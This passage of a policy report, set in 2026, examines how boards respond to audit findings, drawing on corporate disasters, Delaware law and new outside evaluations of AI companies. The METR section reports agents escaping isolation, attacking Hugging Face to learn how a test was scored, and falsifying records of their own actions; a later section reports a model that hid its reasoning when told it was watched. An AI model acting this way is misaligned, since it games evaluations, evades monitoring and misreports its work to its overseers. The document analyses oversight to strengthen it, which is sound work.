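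The refinery's managers and some executives above them knew about these problems, but nobody established that the directors had read the consultants' survey. The Safety Board concluded that the directors had not effectively overseen the prevention of major accidents and that none of them had specific responsibility for it.

Money was the main reason for delay. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999, and late in 2004 it asked for another 25%. The head of the Texas City refinery requested more money because of the plant's condition, and his superiors at first refused. BP also treated a decline in injuries such as falls and cuts as a sign that the refinery was getting safer, although the rate of such injuries is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The situation resembled that of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who hurried because only speed earned a bonus.

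By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions agreed after its investigations of process-safety incidents. Staff also recorded safety requirements as met when they were not, so a director who asked for a list of completed actions might have been falsely reassured.

The accident cost BP more than $1.5 billion. Connecting one unit to a flare would have cost a small fraction of that, so leaving it unconnected looks like a poor decision even for a company that cared only about profit. BP's executives seem to have misjudged the risk, which is the situation where Schuett's auditors should be most useful. BP's auditors had reported the broader problem of rule-breaking the year before, but no one turned their general complaint into a specific demand that the directors had to accept or refuse.

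### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's directors would have difficulty claiming they didn't know about examiners' findings, because the Federal Reserve sends these to a bank's board as well as its managers. The bank had 31 findings open when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

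In November 2021 the examiners issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who wanted their money back. In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight, the bank's risk management and its internal audit. The bank responded with plans and committees. Its board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year.

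Meanwhile the bank protected its profits. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As rates rose in 2022, it removed hedges that would have limited the losses, because the hedges were reducing short-term earnings. When its models showed it was over its risk limits, managers changed the models' assumptions. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and included no measure of risk.

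On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators closed it the next morning. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had to cover the losses, sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors in January 2025.

Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that informed directors may leave findings open, but it is imperfect. The review blames the directors for failing to hold managers to account, but it also says managers gave them inadequate information about the risks. The examiners were also slow, raising no formal finding about interest-rate risk until November 2022 and allowing months for remedies. The bank had tripled in size in about two years, which is slower than frontier AI companies are growing, and its controls were always behind as a result.

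### What reached Boeing's board about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Some people at Boeing saw signs of danger years before the 737 MAX crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

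Boeing was in a hurry because its European competitor, Airbus, was already selling a more efficient aircraft. Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 would not need simulator training for the new one. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did. An engineer who wanted pilots to practise an MCAS failure in a simulator was therefore proposing a change that Boeing knew would be very expensive.

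Neither the test result nor the survey is known to have reached the directors. According to the account that a Delaware court accepted for the purpose of an early ruling in 2021, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular time for discussing it. Management's reports dealt mainly with production and costs. After the first crash, the directors accepted assurances that the aircraft was safe, and in February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation. The second aircraft crashed the following month.

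Before the first crash in October 2018, Boeing's board heard too little about safety because it had never asked anyone to report on it. After that crash, the board knew that a new aircraft had crashed and that the software was under suspicion, but it left the matter to management. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months after the second crash, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In January 2021, the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

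### Two companies that acted

In spring 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom, found that accountants had recorded billions of dollars of everyday costs as investments, which turned losses into profits. When the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit, she went to the chair of the audit committee instead.

The committee heard from both sides on 20 June. By 25 June the board had dismissed Sullivan and WorldCom had told the public that it had misstated $3.8 billion. These actions ruined the company, which filed for bankruptcy the next month. The report of the board's special investigative committee (2003) severely criticizes the directors' earlier passivity, but they acted within days once they had an auditor's specific finding.

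WorldCom is the closest case to a direct test of Schuett's proposal, and it supports the proposal. Auditors with a right to the documents found what the board had missed, and a separate route to the directors let them bypass an executive who wanted delay. However, the directors had little choice but to act, because the accounting rules were clear and hiding a known fraud from investors would have been a crime. They could not have recorded it in the minutes as an accepted risk, as the directors in the case of the untested cyber filter did.

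The drug company Merck's decision to withdraw its painkiller Vioxx is closer to a product-safety case. In September 2004 outside monitors recommended stopping a trial of the drug because patients taking it were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide within about a week. The drug had earned $2.5 billion the year before, and Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. The chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, took public responsibility for the decision in testimony to the Senate, so the case is weaker evidence about directors. Merck had also explained away a worrying trial in 2000. The later trial was harder to dispute because it compared Vioxx with a placebo and outside monitors were watching the results.

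### What Delaware law expects of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide what their directors owe them. In a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, the Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the rule in 2006. A director can be liable in two situations:

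- The board made no real attempt to set up a reporting system.
- The board had such a system but consciously ignored what it revealed. Lawyers call the warnings in these cases red flags.

The first situation seemed almost theoretical until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), since nearly every board can point to some committee. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria and critical inspection reports, but none of this appeared in the board's minutes. The directors argued that the company followed food-safety rules and that managers discussed operations with them.

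The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough. Food safety was central to a company that sold only food, so the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it. The court pointed out that the board had no food safety committee, no regular agenda item on the subject and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The court let the shareholders' case go ahead, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

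A 2021 ruling applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing. The judge found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and ignored a red flag after it. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

### Why these claims rarely succeed

The judge who decided Caremark warned that a claim that directors failed in their oversight might be the hardest kind in corporate law to win, and most of these cases end in dismissal. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness or a terrible outcome is not enough. A board that discusses a warning and chooses a weak response will usually win, because courts do not second-guess business decisions made in good faith.

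Shareholders must also sue on the company's behalf, and first have to persuade a judge that the current directors can't fairly decide whether to bring the case. To get the documents they need for this, they can inspect company records under Delaware law. But a 2025 law restricted inspection mainly to formal papers such as minutes and material sent to the board, so shareholders may never find a warning that stayed in executives' e-mails.

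Lawsuits over safety face a further obstacle, because courts have been much more willing to let claims proceed when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went wrong. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers had used its products to break into thousands of customers' systems. The company's security had been poor, but the shareholders had not connected the directors to any breach of a legal requirement.

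Any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed, and insurers often pay them. Under the earlier decision rule, a successful claim adds little to the share of harm the company bears. But it threatens directors with embarrassment and some personal risk, which may matter more to a wealthy person with a reputation than one would expect from the average payout.

### What the duty would mean for AI companies

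OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell one kind of product, so a judge could well decide that the safety of their models is as central to them as food safety was to Blue Bell. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

A safety committee that meets regularly would probably protect directors from the claim that they had no oversight system. The law requires a good-faith attempt, so the committee's lack of staff matters little. A rule that certain warnings must go to the board would protect directors better and be more useful for safety.

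Directors can't have ignored a warning they never saw, but an executive who deliberately kept a grave warning from them could be in breach of a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior executives have this duty as well as directors, and must report serious red flags upwards.

The Hugging Face breach was public, so OpenAI's directors all knew about it. If they had then done nothing about monitoring, shareholders could have compared them to Boeing's board after the first crash. The pauses and new controls make that comparison hard to sustain. But the power to halt a model at OpenAI belongs to a charity, which has no shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California would be the most likely to enforce its directors' duties.

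The directors in the cyber filter example would probably not be held liable, because they discussed the finding and recorded a reason for waiting. The company broke its own safety framework, but that is illegal only if a statute makes the framework binding. If one did, the auditors' paper would be evidence that the directors knowingly left a legal breach in place. The threat of a lawsuit therefore strengthens internal audit only where the audit tests compliance with a law.

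### How far the comparison goes

The four failures are all drawn from disasters. Investigators would have had no reason to write a long report on a refinery whose board had paid for a flare in time, so these cases can show how audit findings go unaddressed but not how often. GAO's figures and the surveys depend less on disasters, but they do not separate out the expensive safety findings that matter here.

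People in these industries also understood the risks. Engineers had known for decades that fuel vapour explodes, and bankers knew that bonds lose value when rates rise. A director who ignored such a warning was ignoring settled knowledge. In AI, experts still disagree about how likely a model is to escape control or help someone build a weapon, so a director can reject a finding and sincerely believe that the auditor is exaggerating. In this respect, AI boards will probably be harder to persuade than BP's or Boeing's.

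Auditors in older industries also had outside standards to apply. Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at WorldCom, could show that the company had broken an accounting rule, and inspectors could test whether ice cream contained listeria. An auditor of an AI company can often cite only the company's own framework, which the company can revise.

The speed of AI development can make it either harder or easier for a board to act on findings in time. The liquidity findings at Silicon Valley Bank had been open for about 16 months when the bank failed, long enough for an AI company to release four major models. But an AI company can also withdraw a faulty update within days, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, while BP would have had to shut part of a refinery to rebuild it.

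## Do outside auditors report the truth, and do companies act on it?

Four economists rechecked pollution auditors' work at random in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure how often auditors tell the truth, which can't be learned from records of disasters. Their trial tested the arrangement that most worries critics of AI audits, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditors.

### How Gujarat's auditors behaved when plants no longer paid them

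Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission an outside audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors admitted that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing the readings.

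Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed audits of this kind. They left half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
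- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- They had a technical agency repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by these rechecks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, many with readings just under it. The changes cut that rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

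Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor only with themselves, they found that the same auditors were more truthful about plants that had not hired them. The reform therefore did not depend on finding more honest people. This matters for AI evaluators because arguments about whether they are trustworthy often focus on their character and friends rather than the terms of their work.

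Average pollution from the plants also fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, an average plant would become cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator, which could fine or close plants, kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

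Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without rechecks, or central payment without either. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that accuracy pay helped by itself in the second year. The trial therefore only partly supports a pooled fund to pay AI auditors, since the fund would copy one part of the package.

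Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI model. A second technician can measure the same waste water a week later and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Rechecks could still catch an AI evaluator who skipped the work or left out a bad result. The larger difference is that Gujarat's plants had to accept the auditor they were given, while the AI companies made their agreements voluntarily and negotiated the terms.

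### What Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess during training whether models are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend (The Tribune, 2026, *Must slow the pace down*). Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would adopt the idea of "independent evaluators with employee-like access" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

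Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, despite the two companies' existing business ties. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is responsible for testing models, trying to make them misbehave, and assessing whether they behave as intended. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the arrangement was still at an early stage in mid-October, and Anthropic was offering Faculty less access and weaker publication rights than its main evaluator. Accenture alone would not have fulfilled Amodei's pledge.

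### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The main evaluator is METR, and Anthropic announced their agreement on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

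Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR can dispute a removal in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are close to what Amodei promised, and much stronger than those of Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators, who could publish without permission but would see less than METR does.

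METR can't examine customer data or legally privileged information, which is reasonable, but it also can't examine model architecture, which can matter for safety. Tomek Korbak's warning at OpenAI concerned designs that might let a model reason without writing its reasoning down. An evaluator without access to the architecture would have to infer a switch to such a design from the model's behaviour.

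METR's six evaluators are also few for a company of Anthropic's size. The figures for July's staff petition imply that Anthropic had about 5,600 employees, or about 930 for each evaluator. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand, who owns a security firm, calls the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hopes other companies will copy it. Both can be right, because six people with good access will learn a lot about the few things they choose to study.

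Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the comparison fails for a more basic reason: bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it. Silicon Valley Bank's slow response to the Federal Reserve's examiners suggests that even penalties may not be enough.

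### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers. Transluce builds tools for understanding how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The terms in the table come mainly from NDTV for Anthropic and from thezvi, who reproduces much of the text OpenAI and Apollo published.

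| Agreement | Duration | Subject | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Early stage | Tests of models and their behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
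| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Approved staff, others on request | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR | A first phase, of unclear length | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
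| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's assessors will get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will examine, but METR can decide what to look for and design its own experiments. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine OpenAI's control and that OpenAI could detect a model reasoning about doing so. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess.

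But the assessments are narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was one of the main jobs in Amodei's plan. The first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on models in training and internal use, so they would probably miss a skipped test like the one in the cyber filter example.

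Transluce's second assessment could be the most informative about how OpenAI makes decisions, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect releases. Outsiders rarely get to see what happens to a worrying result. So far, the two organisations have only stated their intentions.

### Whom the assessors can talk to

Apollo can speak to employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have to trust OpenAI not to mind, which may be hard so soon after the dismissal of the three safety researchers.

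OpenAI also controls how Apollo can use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor has been switched off during some training runs. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but readers told only that OpenAI "declined to confirm a statement" won't know whether the statement was about a switched-off monitor or something trivial.

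None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The lack of access to messages is a serious gap, because written messages have been the best evidence in several of the known cases. Executives replied by e-mail to the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, and an evaluator restricted to model tests and approved interviews could easily have missed those replies.

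### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. Mikita Balesni, another, wrote that when he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, he asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Both have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

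OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

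This defence of a pilot is fair, but it is less persuasive because Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier, when there were no standards either. OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House accord, which requires much less than Altman had promised. Unless the later phases add permanent evaluators who can speak freely to staff, OpenAI will not have done what he said it would. thezvi largely agrees, but also notes that OpenAI chose credible organisations and that nobody had forced it to do so.

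### Who pays and who chooses

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it accepts free use of the companies' models for its experiments. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire audit costs at the lowest assurance level. METR could pay for this itself, which would make it easier to answer people who question its independence.

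It is less clear who pays the other three assessors at OpenAI. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for the company. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but OpenAI might return with a better offer, which gives Goodfire an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all their own assessors. METR's refusal of fees resembles one of the four changes in the Gujarat trial, since the company doesn't pay for its own audit. The AI agreements lack the other three: random assignment, independent rechecks and rewards for accuracy. Rechecks would be the easiest to add, because a company could let a second organisation repeat a random part of an assessment with the same access. The companies might welcome this, since it would also expose an evaluator who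 exaggerated a risk.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest public account by outsiders of a failure at a frontier AI company. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

They found that OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks in a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they managed to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would score their answers.

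Some agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Wells Fargo's managers could give the board misleading numbers, but auditors of AI companies face a new problem, because the records may be false even when every employee is honest.

The investigation also shows that a test of one model can reveal little about a company. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, OpenAI used this model and others in the test that led to the breach. An evaluation of a single model might not have revealed what hundreds of agents would do together.

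OpenAI responded well to some of METR's complaints. It first invited the researchers for two days, then invited them back when they had questions about how it had selected the data. When they noted that the data was incomplete, it invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. The researchers then had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

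OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says it disclosed in the published report any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

The limits on scope probably mattered more. METR had seven questions to answer, all about what the agents did and why, and it gives a good account of that. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. METR therefore did not audit the decisions that let the agents escape. It did not examine who had ignored warnings about monitoring, what the directors knew, or whether the company's fixes would work.

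METR says in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Auditors in Gujarat shaded their reports to keep a paying client. METR had no fee at stake, but it did have an interest in keeping its access to AI companies.

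### Recommendations that companies accepted

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and the developer can't withdraw them. So before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and asked METR, SecureBio and another outside expert to review its method. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent, and gave its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones.

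More companies should publish a list like OpenAI's, because it lets outsiders see which recommendations the company refused and judge its reasons. METR published its own summary two months later, including OpenAI's follow-up, so readers could compare the two accounts. But most of the recommendations concerned better tests and clearer reporting, which OpenAI could carry out without giving up the release. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's directors saw the recommendations.

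Anthropic has responded to METR mainly by revising documents. In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Both organisations revised their texts during the process, and METR judged the redactions justified. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February. By 3 March Anthropic had given METR a revised version, which METR reviewed separately. An outside reviewer can evidently get Anthropic to improve its argument, but a developer determined to mislead such a review could probably still do so, because it supplies much of the evidence.

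METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger that AI would speed up AI research faster than people could keep it safe. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, but METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took later changes into account and still found the support inadequate.

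METR's public rejection of Anthropic's safety argument is the clearest example of an outside reviewer doing this to a frontier AI company. METR said that Anthropic had not made its case, but did not say that the models were dangerous. There is no public sign that Anthropic restricted a model as a result. Investors' reactions are not visible because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded.

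By October METR was researching the same question itself, and it published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. This appears to be the report that, according to Boise State Public Radio, raised concern about how close the leading companies are to automating AI development. If so, better access let METR replace a weak survey with its own evidence, and Anthropic did not stop it from publishing an uncomfortable result. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the methods of a later risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

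In October, METR and Redwood Research also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI widened the monitoring's coverage and said it had fixed the gaps that affected its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### Has an outside finding cost a company much?

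There is no clear public case of a frontier AI company giving up a launch, or a large amount of revenue, because of an outside evaluator's finding. OpenAI's expensive pauses in August and September 2026 followed its own tests and accidents. Its known responses to outsiders have been cheaper. It ran more tests, supplied more data and repaired faults. Under the earlier decision rule, even a selfish board would usually approve these steps, so they are very weak evidence of what a board would do if a finding threatened a launch or a large amount of revenue.

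Two cases suggest that companies are less accommodating when a launch is at stake. Britain's AI Security Institute found a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. But OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

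This resembles the cyber filter example, although OpenAI did more than that company, because other testers had tried to get past the final version. OpenAI could also have waited for the institute to confirm the fix. A short delay would have had some downside, and the institute couldn't require one.

The other case concerns Astra, the model whose hacking skills had led OpenAI to pause some of its training. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in about half of the safety tests, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released Astra.

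Rodriguez does not identify the testers, so this may not have been an outside finding. It is also unknown whether their doubts reached the directors. An inconclusive test is easier to dismiss than a broken filter because the testers have found no specific fault to fix. But if a company can launch whenever the evidence is unclear, it has little reason to pay for clearer evidence.

A company can also avoid an awkward finding by not inviting the tester. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Five weeks later it reached an agreement with METR, so a general fear of scrutiny probably doesn't explain the decision. But Anthropic could choose its testers, whereas a plant in the Gujarat trial had to accept the auditor it was assigned.

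Merck gave up a great deal when it withdrew Vioxx after an outside warning. But the monitors' evidence was hard to dispute, and Merck would have faced regulators and lawsuits if it had kept selling the drug. AI evaluators rarely have evidence that clear. When they do, a company's response will depend partly on whether anyone can penalise it for carrying on.

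## What AI law requires a board to hear and to answer

Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant that ignored an honest audit. AI companies have had much less to fear from officials, but this is changing. Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risks, the European Union has begun to enforce its own rules, and the companies have made promises to the White House and to state attorneys general. Most of these laws and promises cover what a company must publish or report to officials, and only some mention directors.

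The table shows how each one treats a board that would rather not act on a finding, as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Must the finding reach the board? | Must the board respond? | Can the public see the response? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Some staff warnings, every quarter | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation, but not for failing to tell the board |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently not | Apparently not | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
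| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | It can see the auditor's findings | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | The company must decide whether the risk is acceptable | Mostly not | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| OpenAI's agreement with attorneys general | No rule on which findings | The committee may act but doesn't have to | No | None fixed; the attorneys general could sue |

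### SB 53 and the directors' quarterly papers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The most important rule for boards is in the whistleblower section. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and must send monthly updates to the person who reported it. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

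This rule would probably not have helped the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. They wrote in 2026, when the law already applied, but the rule covers only reports that staff send through the anonymous process, so an executive who receives an e-mail need not pass it on. The employee must also believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. A complaint that monitoring is patchy might not meet either condition.

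The report may also arrive too late. If an engineer reports an untested filter two weeks before a launch, the directors might first read about it more than two months after the launch. They don't have to discuss it or reply. The fines in SB 53 do not cover this rule. Employees can sue over breaches of the whistleblower section and recover their legal fees, but they have no obvious way to find out whether the directors saw their report.

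Even so, the rule is better than a director learning about a skipped safety review because an employee happened to take her aside. It also appears to require the company to share the reports themselves, so a manager could not lawfully remove an awkward recommendation first.

SB 53 does more about companies that break their own safety frameworks. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the cyber filter example, if the published framework included the skipped test, the directors who left the filter untested knowingly let a breach of the law continue, and a shareholder suing them in Delaware would have a stronger case.

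But under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework, and it can loosen the rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it does not forbid such a change.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. They have a defence if they spoke reasonably and in good faith. An audit finding can take that defence away. A company that wrongly announces that filter testing is complete may have made an honest mistake, but it can't repeat the claim after its auditors have shown it is wrong.

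The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

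The public won't see the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised totals.

### Audits required by state law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

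The amendments made the law weaker for this purpose. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version omits both third-party audits and whistleblower protection. New York also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to JD Supra. (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says that New York requires a single audit, which seems to describe an earlier draft.)

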